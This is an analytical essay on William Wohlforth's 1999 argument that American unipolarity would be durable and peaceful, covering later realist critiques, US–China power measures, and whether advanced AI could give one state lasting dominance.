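# Wohlforth's "The Stability of a Unipolar World" and the prospect of AI-enabled hegemony

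## What Wohlforth argued in 1999

In a unipolar world, one state is clearly more powerful than any other. The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 put the United States in that position, and for the rest of the decade most scholars of international relations expected its lead to be brief. William Wohlforth, a political scientist then at Georgetown University, argued instead in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that unipolarity was both durable and peaceful.

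Wohlforth used "stability" to mean both peace and durability. Nuno Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured* (2011), traces the double meaning to Kenneth Waltz, the founder of the "neorealist" school. Waltz defined stability that way in a 1964 essay on the two-superpower world of the Cold War, and later dropped peace from the definition. Wohlforth wrote his article as a sequel to that essay and returned to the older definition. He argued that no state would start a contest with the United States for leadership, because none could hope to win. He added that the United States had both the means and the motive to limit security competition among the other major powers. He needed a separate argument to show that unipolarity would last, and most of the field thought he was wrong about that.

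### Poles, balancing and hegemony

Polarity is the number of states in the top rank of power. A system with one such state is unipolar, with two bipolar, and with three or more multipolar. *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences* (Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth 2009) gives the conventional test, which is that a pole must command an especially large share of the resources states use to get their way and excel in every component of power: population and territory, natural resources, economic capacity, military strength and institutional competence. Scholars largely agree that four or more states passed this test before 1945, two from about 1950, and one after the Soviet collapse. The test covers only a state's resources, not its ability to turn them into influence, and much of the disagreement in the 1990s came from confusing the two.

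No authority stands above states to protect them from one another, a condition realists call anarchy. Realists explain world politics mainly by power and by states' need to protect themselves. Because of anarchy, they usually expect that when one state grows too strong, the others will balance against it. A state can balance internally, by building up its own arms, or externally, by forming alliances. It can instead bandwagon, which means siding with the stronger state.

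A unipole (the single state at the top) is not a hegemon in the strict sense, because other states keep real freedom of action, particularly on matters they care about more than it does. Monteiro writes that a unipole strong enough to control how all other states behaved abroad would be a hegemon, and hierarchy would have replaced anarchy. Wohlforth and his contemporaries often used "hegemon" more loosely, for any leading state, so their "American hegemony" usually means only unipolarity.

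### The consensus he opposed

The columnist Charles Krauthammer named the period the "unipolar moment" in the journal *Foreign Affairs* in 1990/91. According to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Primacy and Unipolar Moment*, he was arguing against people who expected Europe, Japan and China to rise quickly and take the Soviet Union's place. But the word "moment" also suited those who thought American primacy would be short.

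By 1999 Samuel Huntington, in *The Lonely Superpower*, thought the unipolar moment had already passed. On his definition, a unipolar system has one superpower, no significant major powers and many minor ones, so the superpower can settle important international issues alone. Rome came close to this, as did China at times within East Asia. The United States of the 1990s did not, because it could block what other states wanted but needed some of them to get anything important done. Huntington called this hybrid system "uni-multipolar" and expected it to last one or two decades before a truly multipolar century began.

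Neorealists reached a similar forecast from theory. They argued that concentrated power threatens other states whatever its holder intends, so those states will eventually act to restore a balance. Waltz, writing in Ikenberry's collection *America Unrivaled* (2002), called unipolarity the least durable of all configurations, and Christopher Layne had made a related case since 1993. The German commentator Josef Joffe argued from history that the next-strongest powers had joined forces against Napoleon, Louis XIV, the Habsburgs, Hitler and Stalin. Brooks and Wohlforth quote his passage in *American Primacy in Perspective* (2002) to dispute it. Public opinion was moving in the same direction as the neorealists, and by the end of the decade more than 40 percent of Americans told pollsters that their country was just one of several leading powers.

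Wohlforth thought that Huntington was holding the United States to a stricter standard than earlier powers had faced. The European great powers often failed to get their way in the Balkans in the nineteenth century but were still called great powers, and the United States remained a superpower after it lost in Vietnam. Brooks and Wohlforth also point out that the nineteenth-century system had six to eight poles among roughly 30 states, while the system of 2002 had one pole among nearly 200. Far more happens at the regional level in a world with so many states and only one pole, so a superpower's failure to manage all of it is poor evidence that it has rivals.

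### A definition that settles part of the argument

Wohlforth defined unipolarity by whether other states can balance against the strongest one. Wang Yiwei and Tang Xiaosong (2000) followed the 1999 article step by step in *从霸权稳定论到单极稳定论* ("From Hegemonic Stability Theory to Unipolar Stability Theory") and quoted the key passage, in which Wohlforth wrote that a counterbalance is impossible in a unipolar system, and that once one becomes possible the system is no longer unipolar. In his chapter for Ikenberry's volume, he described this as a threshold. Every system has some concentration of power in the strongest state beyond which balancing would require too much of the others to be worth trying, and a system past that point is unipolar.

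Like Wohlforth, Huntington wrote that an alliance against the leader cannot form in a unipolar world, because the other states are too weak to mount one. They disagreed about whether Russia, China, Europe and the rest were that weak.

So one part of the durability claim is true by definition. If "unipolar" means "beyond balancing," no coalition can balance a unipole, and a coalition that succeeded would show only that the system had already stopped being unipolar. But whether the United States had crossed the threshold for unipolarity by 1999, and how long it would remain above it, are questions of fact, provided that one can identify the threshold without waiting to see whether anyone balances.

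Wohlforth tried to locate the unipolar threshold using measured shares of power and geography, but only partly succeeded. According to Wang and Tang, he held that a unipole needs less than the 50 percent of capabilities that many analysts assumed, but this doesn't establish how much less. Whether France under Napoleon counts as a unipole depends on where one draws the line. In the 2002 chapter, Wohlforth judged that France crossed the threshold within Europe during the years of its Grand Empire. Monteiro denies that the system was unipolar, since Napoleon was no match for the British navy. If Wohlforth is right about France, crossing the threshold does little to guarantee that unipolarity will last, because Napoleon's supremacy ended within a few years.

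His later work is more guarded on this point. Ikenberry and colleagues identify a unipole as a state whose resources put it in a class by itself, and they grant that unipolarity will eventually end. In a still later article, *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers in the Twenty-first Century*, Brooks and Wohlforth call polarity "too blunt an instrument" for tracking change from one kind of system to another. That is a considerable concession, because durability means how long a system lasts before such a change.

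### Measuring the lead

For the factual half of the case, Wohlforth's 2002 chapter compares the United States with six other major powers, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and Japan. The United States accounted for 43 percent of the seven countries' combined economic output, 40 percent of their high-technology production and half of their research and development. It also accounted for 55 percent of their defense spending and 80 percent of their military research, at a cost of 3 to 4 percent of its own economic output. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put American defense spending in 2000 at $281 billion in 1998 prices, compared with $44 billion for Russia, the next highest, and $23 billion for China.

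The United States was also extending its economic lead. Its economy grew by 27 percent between 1990 and 1998, compared with 15 percent for the European Union and 9 percent for Japan, according to a calculation from OECD statistics in Ikenberry's introduction. Brooks and Wohlforth expected the United States to spend more on defense in 2003 than the next 15 to 20 countries combined.

Wohlforth gave the breadth of American power as much weight as its size. Earlier leaders had been great commercial and naval powers or great land powers, never both. Britain after the Napoleonic Wars led the world in trade and at sea, but France and Russia each outspent it and had more men under arms. In the early 1870s Britain produced 24 percent of the six leading powers' combined output, and the United States already matched that. At the start of the Cold War the United States led in wealth, in the air and at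 sea, while the Soviet Union was better placed to seize territory in Eurasia. Brooks and Wohlforth wrote that by 2002 no state rivaled the United States in any critical dimension of power.

One of Wohlforth's measures is an index of how concentrated capabilities are among the top six powers. It divides the standard deviation of the states' percentage shares by the largest standard deviation possible for that number of states, so it runs from 0 (all equal) to 1 (one state has everything). The index reached its peacetime peak around 1948 to 1952 and was lower in the 1990s, which seems awkward for his argument. Much of the difference arises because the index depends on how far the weakest states lag as well as how far the leader is ahead. Two states that split everything equally, leaving nothing for the other four, score about 0.63. One state with half of everything and five rivals with a tenth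 each scores 0.40, although its lead over the runner-up is five to one. Wohlforth used the index to argue that people who remembered how completely the two superpowers had overshadowed everyone else were bound to find a lone superpower disappointing.

The choice of measure deserves more suspicion. A country's share of output looks larger among the great powers than in the world as a whole. According to Ikenberry and colleagues, the United States produced 46 percent of great-power output in 2006 but 27.5 percent of world output. Adjusting for what money buys in each country, instead of using market exchange rates, lowers the American share of world output to 22.5 percent and nearly doubles that of China, the most likely challenger, from 5.5 to 9.7 percent. The American military lead is not sensitive to this adjustment in the same way.

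### Why he expected it to last

A large lead today does not guarantee a lead in thirty years. Wohlforth argued that unipolarity would last because the American advantage was large and broad and because the United States lies between two oceans.

When a state leads in only one kind of power, rivals can invest in another kind and try to make that the one that counts. This strategy is hard to use against a state that leads in every kind. The United States also benefited from being dominant already. Past coalitions had formed to stop a rising state from overturning the existing order, but by 1999 American dominance was the existing order, and several of the strongest potential balancers were allies who did well out of it. Brooks and Wohlforth found no precedent for a group of subordinate powers toppling an established leader.

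Geography is at least as important to the argument. Power to take and hold territory weakens with distance, so states worry most about their neighbors. The United States is far from every other major power, and those powers are all in or around Eurasia, close to one another. If China, Russia or Germany tried to build enough military strength to trouble Washington, it would frighten its neighbors long before it succeeded, and they would arm against it or turn to the United States for help. Wohlforth therefore thought the unipolar threshold was lower in the modern global system than it had been in Europe.

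Later research gives the prediction some support. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, examined five centuries of coalitions and found that balancing was frequent in Europe but much less so against the leading sea power. The more concentrated power at sea was, the fewer and smaller the opposing coalitions were. Their explanation differs somewhat from Wohlforth's because they stress that sea powers want markets more than other great powers' territory. On their account, whether other states balance depends on the leader's aims as well as its location.

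Wohlforth then considered how unipolarity might end. His critics talked most about an opposing alliance. He thought alliances a poor substitute for a single state's power, because the members must coordinate and each has reason to leave the work to others, since a restored balance protects every state, including those that contributed nothing. An alliance strong enough to check a unipole would also require its members to give up a good deal of independence, often to a neighbor they distrust.

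Wohlforth's best illustration, in the 2002 chapter, is Europe in May 1811. After fifteen years of war, five coalitions against France had failed. Russia, the one continental empire still able to choose sides, was collaborating with Napoleon against Britain, partly because it had designs on Ottoman territory that Britain opposed. The sixth coalition succeeded only after Napoleon had invaded Russia and defeats there and in Spain had shown that France was weaker than everyone supposed. Wohlforth reasoned that if balancing was this hard against a neighboring conqueror, it would be harder still against a richer state across an ocean.

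The record of the 1990s was consistent with Wohlforth's argument. Most major powers cut their defense budgets after 1991, and the "strategic partnership" between Russia and China involved arms sales and joint complaints but no costly commitment. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Waltz had never said when balancing would come, and democracy, nuclear weapons and international institutions would each also explain its absence. Wohlforth acknowledged that the data could not separate these explanations from his own, but he could show that realists need not be surprised by the absence of a balancing alliance.

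A second pole could also emerge through regional unification, if Europe united with one army or a single state came to dominate East Asia or the former Soviet region. Brooks and Wohlforth conceded that a united European Union would qualify, but listed the obstacles. The Union was struggling to assemble a force of 60,000 for peacekeeping and relief, lacked its own airlift and intelligence, and had no body with authority to deploy the force. Creating such a body would mean taking core sovereignty from member states just as the Union was preparing to admit ten or more new ones. In the other regions, a state trying to unite its neighbors would face the local resistance already described.

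That left uneven growth, which Wohlforth regarded as the only process that could really end unipolarity. In a passage Wang and Tang quote, he wrote that alliances do not change the structure of the system and that the fate of unipolarity depends on the major powers' relative growth rates and innovative capacity. He forecast that for many decades no state was likely to be able to take on the United States in any of the underlying elements of power. In the 2002 version with Brooks, the reason is that the United States was both big and rich, while every possible challenger was only one or the other. China and India would need at least a generation to become rich, and low birth rates would keep Japan and the European states from becoming big.

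China was the most important case. Half of its workforce was still in agriculture, most of its weapons were decades old, and the United States had outspent it on technological development by more than twenty to one in the 1990s. Brooks and Wohlforth noted that China's intelligence agency expected the country to have between a third and slightly more than half of American capabilities in 2020. Even if its total output caught up, they argued, the gaps in technology, military power and geography would remain. This is the most vulnerable step in the argument because it depends on growth rates, which the theory does not determine and which can change considerably from decade to decade, while the collective-action problem and the width of the Pacific stay much the same.

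Wohlforth thought the main threat to unipolarity came from inside the United States. In the article's abstract, he identifies this threat as an American failure to stay involved abroad, and Wang and Tang quote him blaming the short-sightedness of the country's domestic institutions. He thought the United States risked more by doing too little than by doing too much. There was some reason to worry, since in a 1997 poll that Huntington cites, only 13 percent of Americans wanted their country to have a preeminent role in the world, and 74 percent wanted it to share power.

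This worry seems to conflict with the rest of the argument. If the structure of power makes unipolarity last, a change of policy in Washington should not end it. Wohlforth himself argues in the 2002 chapter that America cannot choose to become less powerful, only how to use the power it has. The chapter also contains a way to reconcile the worry with the structural argument. Japan and Germany had the wealth to become great military powers but left their security largely to the United States. If American forces went home, both would have to reconsider, and a more competitive world could produce more capable rivals. Disengagement would then end unipolarity slowly, by giving other states a reason to turn their wealth into arms. Krauthammer had also expected a revival of American isolationism, and in *The Unipolar Moment Revisited* (2002) he admitted he had been wrong.

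## Realist objections and the rise of China

Waltz replied to Wohlforth within a year, in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000). He accepted that the Soviet collapse had produced a unipolar system, and he noted that Wohlforth also expected a balance to return eventually. They disagreed about how long this would take. Waltz thought unipolarity would be brief because the leader would overreach and other states would fear it.

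### Overreach and fear

Waltz expected a state with no equal to weaken itself by taking on too many tasks abroad, because no other state could stop it. He cited the political scientist Ted Robert Gurr, who examined 336 polities and concluded that empires decay mainly by misusing concentrated power. Waltz added that a country facing no serious threat has little reason to keep its policy steady. He wrote that the United States did not act to stop the war in Bosnia until Senator Robert Dole moved to make it an issue in the coming presidential election.

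The budget figures support Wohlforth here. Brooks and Wohlforth put American defense spending at 3.5 percent of output in 2014, after more than a decade of war in Afghanistan and Iraq. That is no higher than the share Wohlforth reported in 2002. But a country can lose public support for its commitments long before it runs out of money. Wertheim (2026), in *The End of Primacy Without Pain*, argues that American aims abroad have become more demanding while Americans want more focus on domestic affairs.

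Weaker states may fear the leader even if it behaves well, because they cannot know what it will do later. Waltz therefore thought some would arm or form alliances whatever Washington intended. He also thought American policy was hastening this response, since expanding NATO alienated Russia and pushed it toward China.

Waltz's candidates to restore the balance were the European Union or a German-led coalition, China, Japan and, in the more distant future, Russia. He called it "a structural anomaly" for a country with a great power's economy to choose not to become one, and he expected Japan to acquire nuclear weapons as its trust in American protection faded. Yet in 2014 Japan spent only 1 percent of its output on defense, and Germany 1.2 percent. Their low spending fits Wohlforth's argument from geography better than Waltz's theory, because both countries have more to fear from nearby powers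 than from the United States. China did rise as Waltz expected. He thought it could sustain growth of 7 to 9 percent for another decade or more, a rate that doubles an economy every eight to ten years.

### Layne's revised forecast

Layne's 1993 article, *The Unipolar Illusion*, gave uneven growth a larger role. Economies grow at different rates, so a leader's relative position changes even if it makes no mistakes. Rising states acquire wider interests and then the military means to protect them, and the leader's power gives them another reason to arm. Layne pointed to France's supremacy around 1660 and Britain's around 1860, after which several new great powers emerged within about fifty years. Wohlforth's answer to the British precedent was that Britain never led on land.

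Layne had expected multipolarity to return by 2010, but in *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006) he admitted that he and Waltz had been wrong to predict a quick end to unipolarity. He gave three reasons. Other major powers felt pressure to align with the United States as well as to oppose it. Russia, China, Germany and Japan all had internal problems that kept them from taking the Soviet Union's place. Finally, balancing against a state that is already dominant is harder than stopping one that is still rising, which Wohlforth had been arguing since 1999.

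Layne still thought the underlying argument was sound. He distinguished balancing, an action by a state, from balance, a result the system may or may not reach. States can therefore balance for years before the distribution of power changes. He also widened the definition of balancing to include "leash-slipping," in which a state that does not fear attack by the leader builds up its forces so it can run its own foreign policy. His cases were Britain's attempt to form a "third force" between the superpowers from 1945 to 1948, Charles de Gaulle's plans for a nuclear-armed France and an independent Western Europe in the 1960s, and the European Union's defense policy after 1999.

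These cases are better evidence that allies wanted to balance American power than that they succeeded. Britain failed because it lacked the resources. The Kennedy administration could not stop the French bomb, but it pressed West Germany into gutting the 1963 treaty on which de Gaulle's European plans depended. Both episodes took place while the Soviet Union was a pole, so they are only indirect evidence of how states behave when the United States is the only one. And if "balancing" includes every ally that arms itself to gain some independence, it covers states that want more freedom within an American-led order as well as states that want to end it.

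Layne had a stronger objection to the argument from geography, which is that the United States may be an ocean away but keeps forces in Europe, East Asia and the Persian Gulf. Rivals have also put aside their quarrels to stop a common enemy, as Britain did with France and Russia before 1914 and with the Soviet Union in 1941. But the enemy in both cases was Germany, which threatened its neighbors with conquest, while leash-slipping applies to states that do not expect an American attack.

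Layne then revised his date. He now thought that great-power rivals would probably not challenge the United States as early as 2010, but he doubted that its hegemony, as he called it, would last until 2030. Wohlforth had written in 1999 that, with good policy, unipolarity might last as long as bipolarity had, which was 45 years. Layne took this to mean until about 2030 (counting from 1991 gives 2036).

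### Testing a prediction without a date

Waltz argued in 2000 that his theory could predict the return of a disrupted balance of power but not its timing, because it concerns the pressures on states and not how particular governments respond to them. He thought the new balance would seem, in historical perspective, to have come "in the blink of an eye." He also argued that critics could not refute the theory by showing that states side with the strong more often than they balance, because it predicts only a strong tendency for major states to balance "when they have to."

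If the only sign that states had to balance is that they did, no observation can contradict the claim that states balance when they have to. Wohlforth's definition of unipolarity makes part of his own claim just as hard to refute.

An undated prediction can still lose support gradually. Suppose a new balance of power has the same chance of forming every year. If that chance were one in ten, unipolarity would have had about a 2.5 percent chance of surviving the 35 years from 1991 to 2026. If it were one in fifty, the chance of surviving would have been about 49 percent. A long wait is therefore strong evidence against a prediction that balance would form soon, though it hardly counts against one that allowed a century or two. Waltz wrote in 2000 that multipolarity was "developing before our eyes," so it is hard to read him as allowing that much time.

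The cause of China's rise matters as well as its timing, because a new great power confirms balance-of-power theory only if concern about the leading state helped produce it. Brooks and Wohlforth hold that China's economic growth had nothing to do with balancing. Layne disagreed, and described China as first closing the economic and technological gap to avoid a premature arms race and lay the foundation for later military balancing. But a government that only wanted its country to be rich would have behaved in much the same way for the first few decades.

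Most of the examples in this debate come from modern Europe. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) provides a wider test, using eight case studies that span more than two thousand years. The cases, which a companion book presents at length (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, *The Balance of Power in World History*, 2007), include the Middle East under Assyria, the Greek cities facing Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India and China, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. Balancing failed often enough that Wohlforth and his colleagues judged the record inconsistent with any theory that predicts a tendency toward balance.

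Ancient China is the clearest case in which balancing failed. Victoria Hui's chapter, *The Triumph of Domination in the Ancient Chinese System* (2007), covers the centuries of competition that ended in 221 BC, when the state of Qin conquered its last rival and founded an empire. Hui argues that in such systems either the would-be conqueror or the states resisting it can win, because conquerors have strategies of their own, including dividing their opponents.

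The historical cases are strong evidence that balance is not the normal result wherever states compete. They are weaker evidence for Wohlforth's forecast, because Assyria, Rome and Qin prevailed by conquering their rivals, whereas a unipole has to keep its lead while the others remain independent. Wohlforth was also a party to the dispute, but Daniel Nexon, who reviewed four books on the subject, reached a similar verdict on balance-of-power theory. In a post on the blog Duck of Minerva, *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), he wrote that the evidence contradicts the theory's stronger versions. A weak version is still defensible, but only if it separates the mechanisms Waltz described from his predictions about the system as a whole, much as Layne had done.

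### Why Brooks and Wohlforth stopped counting poles

China's output at market exchange rates rose from 20 percent of America's in 2006 to 60 percent in 2014. In 2015, Brooks and Wohlforth decided that unipolarity was the wrong concept for measuring such a change. A system has either one pole or more than one, so people who think in these terms tend to conclude that either everything or nothing has changed. Under Monteiro's definition, a great power must be able to sustain military operations outside its own region. The world would therefore remain unipolar even if China's economy grew to ten times the size of America's, as long as China chose not to build a global military. Brooks and Wohlforth admitted that their own earlier definition did not specify how far the lead had to shrink before unipolarity ended.

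They also complained that counting poles across centuries requires crude measures, such as total output and military spending, which had hidden the Soviet Union's decline in the 1980s as technology became more important. They added that a count of poles does not show whether a rising state could change the system simply by deciding to spend more on its military.

Brooks and Wohlforth proposed replacing poles with four ascending ranks: great power, emerging potential superpower, potential superpower and superpower. An emerging potential superpower has, or will soon have, a large enough economy to compete for the top rank but not the technology. A potential superpower has both. It becomes a superpower once it has acquired the full range of weapons needed to project power globally and learned to use them together. Brooks and Wohlforth classed China as the only emerging potential superpower,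 above Russia, Japan and Germany. They called the resulting system "1+1+X," where X is the number of ordinary great powers.

They placed China there, and no higher, because it was getting much less out of technology than it was putting in. China's spending on research and development rose from $25 billion in 2000 to more than $200 billion in 2011, and its universities were granting almost as many science and engineering doctorates as America's. But the United States received $105 billion a year in royalties and license fees, and China less than $1 billion. Half of China's exports were goods assembled from imported parts, and foreign companies controlled 84 percent of that trade. Since investment in research takes years to pay off, these figures could mean either that China was stuck well behind the United States or that it was about to catch up.

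They measured military power by "command of the commons," the political scientist Barry Posen's term for command of the open sea, space and the air above 15,000 feet. This depends more on what a country has bought over decades than on its budget in any one year. From 2000 to 2014 the United States spent $8.7 trillion on defense and China $1.5 trillion.

Turning wealth into weapons also takes longer than it once did. Developing an aerospace vehicle took roughly five years in the 1960s, while a combat aircraft now takes 15 to 20. In the 1930s Germany took a few years to go from near-disarmament to a military capable of conquering Europe. Brooks and Wohlforth thought such rapid progress was now possible only in select areas. They likened the nuclear attack submarines China could build to American ones of the 1950s.

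In 1999 Wohlforth's argument that unipolarity would last relied heavily on the size of the American lead, but by 2015 he and Brooks were relying more on how long it would take to close that lead. The newer version is easier to test because they said what to watch for, including whether China could mass-produce capable jet engines and build quiet submarines.

### The 2023 exchange

Brooks and Wohlforth (2023), in *The Myth of Multipolarity*, returned to the vocabulary they had criticized. They argued that the world was still unipolar but had moved from the "total unipolarity" of the 1990s to "partial unipolarity." Of 13 kinds of equipment needed for command of the commons, China had more than a third as much as the United States in only two, military satellites and the combined category of cruisers and destroyers. American firms earned 53 percent of worldwide profits in high-technology industries,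 and Chinese firms earned 6 percent. China's 12 nuclear submarines were still noisy enough for the US Navy to track in deep water. Brooks and Wohlforth conceded that China had created a "fiercely contested zone" near its own shores.

Joshua Shifrinson, a political scientist at the University of Maryland, argues in *The Long Unipolar Moment?* (2023) that Brooks and Wohlforth require too much of a state before counting it as a pole. He points out that great powers have never needed parity with the leader. Scholars count Austria-Hungary, imperial Japan and the Soviet Union as poles, though each was far weaker than the strongest state of its time. These powers also didn't need the best technology, only enough "good enough" equipment to affect the major decisions of other powers.

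Shifrinson also argued that the existence of balancing, however mild, reveals the distribution of power. American officials and experts routinely worry that the United States can no longer meet its commitments in Asia, Europe and the Middle East at once, and Washington is working harder to enlist India and Japan against China. He thinks neither would happen in a unipolar world.

Two other critics in the same exchange objected to what Brooks and Wohlforth had counted. Anne-Marie Slaughter, a former State Department official, said they had left out the European Union, whose output of $17.8 trillion was close to China's. Bilahari Kausikan, a former head of Singapore's foreign ministry, argued that multipolarity now depends on how countries see their choices, and that even friends of the United States will seek more autonomy from it.

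*Brooks and Wohlforth Reply* (2023) argues that the scholars who invented the concept of polarity meant the distribution of resources, and that by this definition the system "remains closer to unipolarity than to bipolarity or multipolarity." It cites America's military, economy, technology firms and alliances. Wohlforth returned to the question that November in a *Lawfare* discussion with the political scientist Robert Keohane and others (Gluck, Brooks and colleagues, 2023).

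The reply is a fair answer to Kausikan, who was talking about influence and perception. It is a weaker answer to Shifrinson, who also counts resources but disputes how many a pole needs. However, lowering the threshold as he does risks implying that there was never a unipolar system for Wohlforth to make forecasts about. John Mearsheimer requires only that a great power be able to put up a serious fight against the leader, and he concludes that the world was already multipolar in 1991.

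The evidence of balancing is also ambiguous. Wohlforth predicted that a rising Eurasian power would drive its neighbors toward the United States, so closer US ties with India and Japan partly support his theory. But how hard the United States works to recruit them suggests that China is more than just another regional power.

### How the 1999 forecast has fared

In October 2025, the International Monetary Fund forecast that year's output at $30.6 trillion for the United States and $19.4 trillion for China. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated military spending in 2024 at $997 billion for the United States and $314 billion for China. Compared with earlier figures, these show that China's rapid advance had slowed or partly reversed on both measures.

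| Measure | Year | United States | China | China as share of US | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, market exchange rates | 2006 | 27.5% of world | 5.5% of world | 20% | Ikenberry and colleagues |
| | 2014 | $17.4 trillion | $10.4 trillion | 60% | Brooks and Wohlforth |
| | 2023 | $26.9 trillion | $19.4 trillion | 72% | Slaughter |
| | 2025 | $30.6 trillion | $19.4 trillion | 63% | International Monetary Fund |
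| Military spending | 2000 (1998 prices) | $281 billion | $23 billion | 8% | Stockholm institute |
| | 2014 | $610 billion | $216 billion | 35% | Brooks and Wohlforth |
| | 2024 | $997 billion | $314 billion | 31% | Stockholm institute |

Exchange rates account for part of this pattern. After adjusting for local prices, the Fund put China's output in 2025 at about $41 trillion, a third larger than America's. The same adjustment would raise China's military spending, though by less for advanced weapons than for soldiers' pay. For 2000 to 2014, China's accumulated military investment was about a sixth of America's. If the two countries kept spending at their 2024 ratio, that share would climb toward a third and then level off. China would have to outspend the United States for many years to reach parity.

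Wohlforth was right that no alliance would form to restore the balance and that neither Europe nor any other region would unite into a second pole. He also identified uneven growth as the process that could end unipolarity, and such growth has been the only serious pressure on it. Unipolarity has outlasted Layne's first deadline by 16 years according to Brooks and Wohlforth's count, though not according to Shifrinson's.

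But Wohlforth also expected that no state would match the United States in any element of power for many decades, and that prediction has failed. China's economy is now larger at purchasing power parity, and the country accounted for about 30 percent of world manufacturing in 2021, according to official figures Kausikan cites. Brooks and Wohlforth had quoted a Chinese intelligence estimate for 2020 that proved close on military spending but too low on output. The remaining American lead is mostly in technology and global military reach, so the case that unipolarity will last now depends on how quickly a rival can acquire them.

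Wohlforth's worry about American disengagement seems more justified now than when Krauthammer dismissed it in 2002. Kupchan, in *Between Two Orders*, urges the United States to help shape a multipolar order as power shifts from West to East. Rose, in *After Hegemony*, writes that Washington is fed up with the burdens of global leadership. Rose describes this as Washington's own decision, not one forced on it by a balancing coalition.

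## Whether AI could give one state a lasting lead

Arguments that AI could bring lasting dominance resemble Wohlforth's mostly because they share his realist premises. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, for example, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) start from international anarchy and name the "Thucydides Trap," the alarm that a rising state provokes in its rivals. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, calls the AI world "bipolar," a term common long before Wohlforth's 1999 article.

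Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, came closest to Wohlforth's question. He wrote in January 2025 that if China could not get millions of advanced chips, the world would be unipolar at least for a while, because only the United States and its allies would have the best models. He thought it possible that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage," since AI can help build better AI. None of these writers cites Wohlforth on this point.

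### Dominance beyond unipolarity

A state has a decisive strategic advantage if its lead is large enough to get its way against all rivals and keep that position. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top and no rival able to threaten it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized both terms. A state could use such an advantage to create a singleton, but countries could also create one by agreeing to a world government. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail* that superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental work) would give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage.

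Wohlforth's theory explains why independent states under anarchy would lose more than they gained by balancing against the strongest one. Under a singleton, or a hegemon in the strict sense, other states no longer have that choice. Such an order might still end through a revolt, a split in its government or a failed succession, but these are domestic problems, on which America's distance from its rivals and the difficulty of forming alliances have little bearing. The long life of American unipolarity is therefore poor evidence that a singleton would last. Wohlforth's theory still applies to the period before dominance is complete, while other states can refuse to do what the leader wants.

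Hendrycks and his co-authors make a similar distinction. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could project power widely and subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrents still worked. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would have overturned the nuclear balance and could decide its rivals' fate. Subnuclear dominance would be an extreme form of unipolarity, while a strategic monopoly would be a decisive strategic advantage.

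Building the most advanced AI would not by itself put a state in either position. *Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 report from the Washington think tank CNAS, sets out five mechanisms that link national power to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches skilled people across a wide range of mental tasks. It concludes that dominance does not follow automatically. The most discussed routes to dominance are AI research itself, economic growth, new weapons and control of chips.

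### AI that speeds up AI research

An AI system that could do AI research would help build a better successor, which could do the same work faster. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* concludes from this that once AI has automated most of the research, the leader's advantage "can only grow" until it is decisive. In the paper's model, superpowers enter a state-sponsored race that ends in one side's dominance, loss of control over the AI, or a major war.

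*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) forecasts that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. It estimates that the world's total research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while three trends in AI multiply to more than thirtyfold a year. The computation used to train leading models was growing about 4.5-fold a year, better algorithms were cutting the computation needed for a given result about threefold a year, and improvements made after the main training run added roughly another factor of three.

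Faster weapons development would undermine the argument Brooks and Wohlforth were making by 2015, which depended on how long a rival would need to catch up. If development went ten times as fast, a combat aircraft that now takes 15 to 20 years would take 18 months to two years. However, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that the acceleration would be greatest in fields such as mathematics and computer science, and smaller where research needs slow or expensive experiments. Test flights and shipbuilding would probably speed up less.

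A given delay also matters more when progress is faster. Suppose one country is six months behind another. The leader is about 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles every year, but four times as capable if it doubles every three months. If progress speeds up for both countries, the rival can therefore stay six months behind and still fall much further behind in capability.

But the gap stops widening once the pace is steady. If capability doubles every three months, a rival that stays six months behind remains at a quarter of the leader's level. The lead keeps growing only if progress continues to accelerate or the rival falls more months behind, perhaps because it lacks chips or can no longer learn from the leader's models. A fourfold lead might let the leader break into every rival's networks, or it might only let the leader finish the same work sooner.

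Segal writes that if AI became self-improving and progress still required enormous amounts of energy, computing power and capital, other countries would never be able to catch up with the United States and China. These include India, Japan, South Korea and the members of the European Union. That outcome would entrench both leaders and produce lasting bipolarity in AI.

A breakthrough can also erase the leader's advantage. Niall Ferguson, Lisa Klaassen and Eric Schmidt give a naval example in an October 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, which Huxiu published in Chinese translation as *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026). When Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, it made its own fleet obsolete along with everyone else's. Germany could then compete in building the new type of ship without first matching a century of British construction.

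### Faster economic growth

Wohlforth thought that only uneven growth could really end unipolarity, so a technology that changes growth rates matters directly to his forecast. A rival with 60 percent of the leader's output, close to China's position at market exchange rates, would catch up in ln(1/0.6)/0.03, or about 17 years, if it grew 3 percentage points a year faster. If the leader instead grew 10 points a year faster, the rival's output after ten years would be 0.6 × e^(−0.10 × 10), or about 22 percent, of the leader's. China's output was 20 percent of US output in 2006, so a decade of such growth would reverse nearly all of its relative rise since then.

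The leader need not be the country that benefits. If the rival grew 10 points faster, it would catch up in about five years.

Hendrycks and his co-authors explain that AI might have such an effect because many capable AI agents could do the work of a skilled workforce, which would let a country turn capital into labor. A country's power would then depend on how good its AI was and how many chips it had to run it. This would weaken the argument that the United States was the only country both big and rich. Population would count for less, which would help the United States against China and India. But it would also help Japan and the European states, which Brooks and Wohlforth had expected to stay too small because of their low birth rates.

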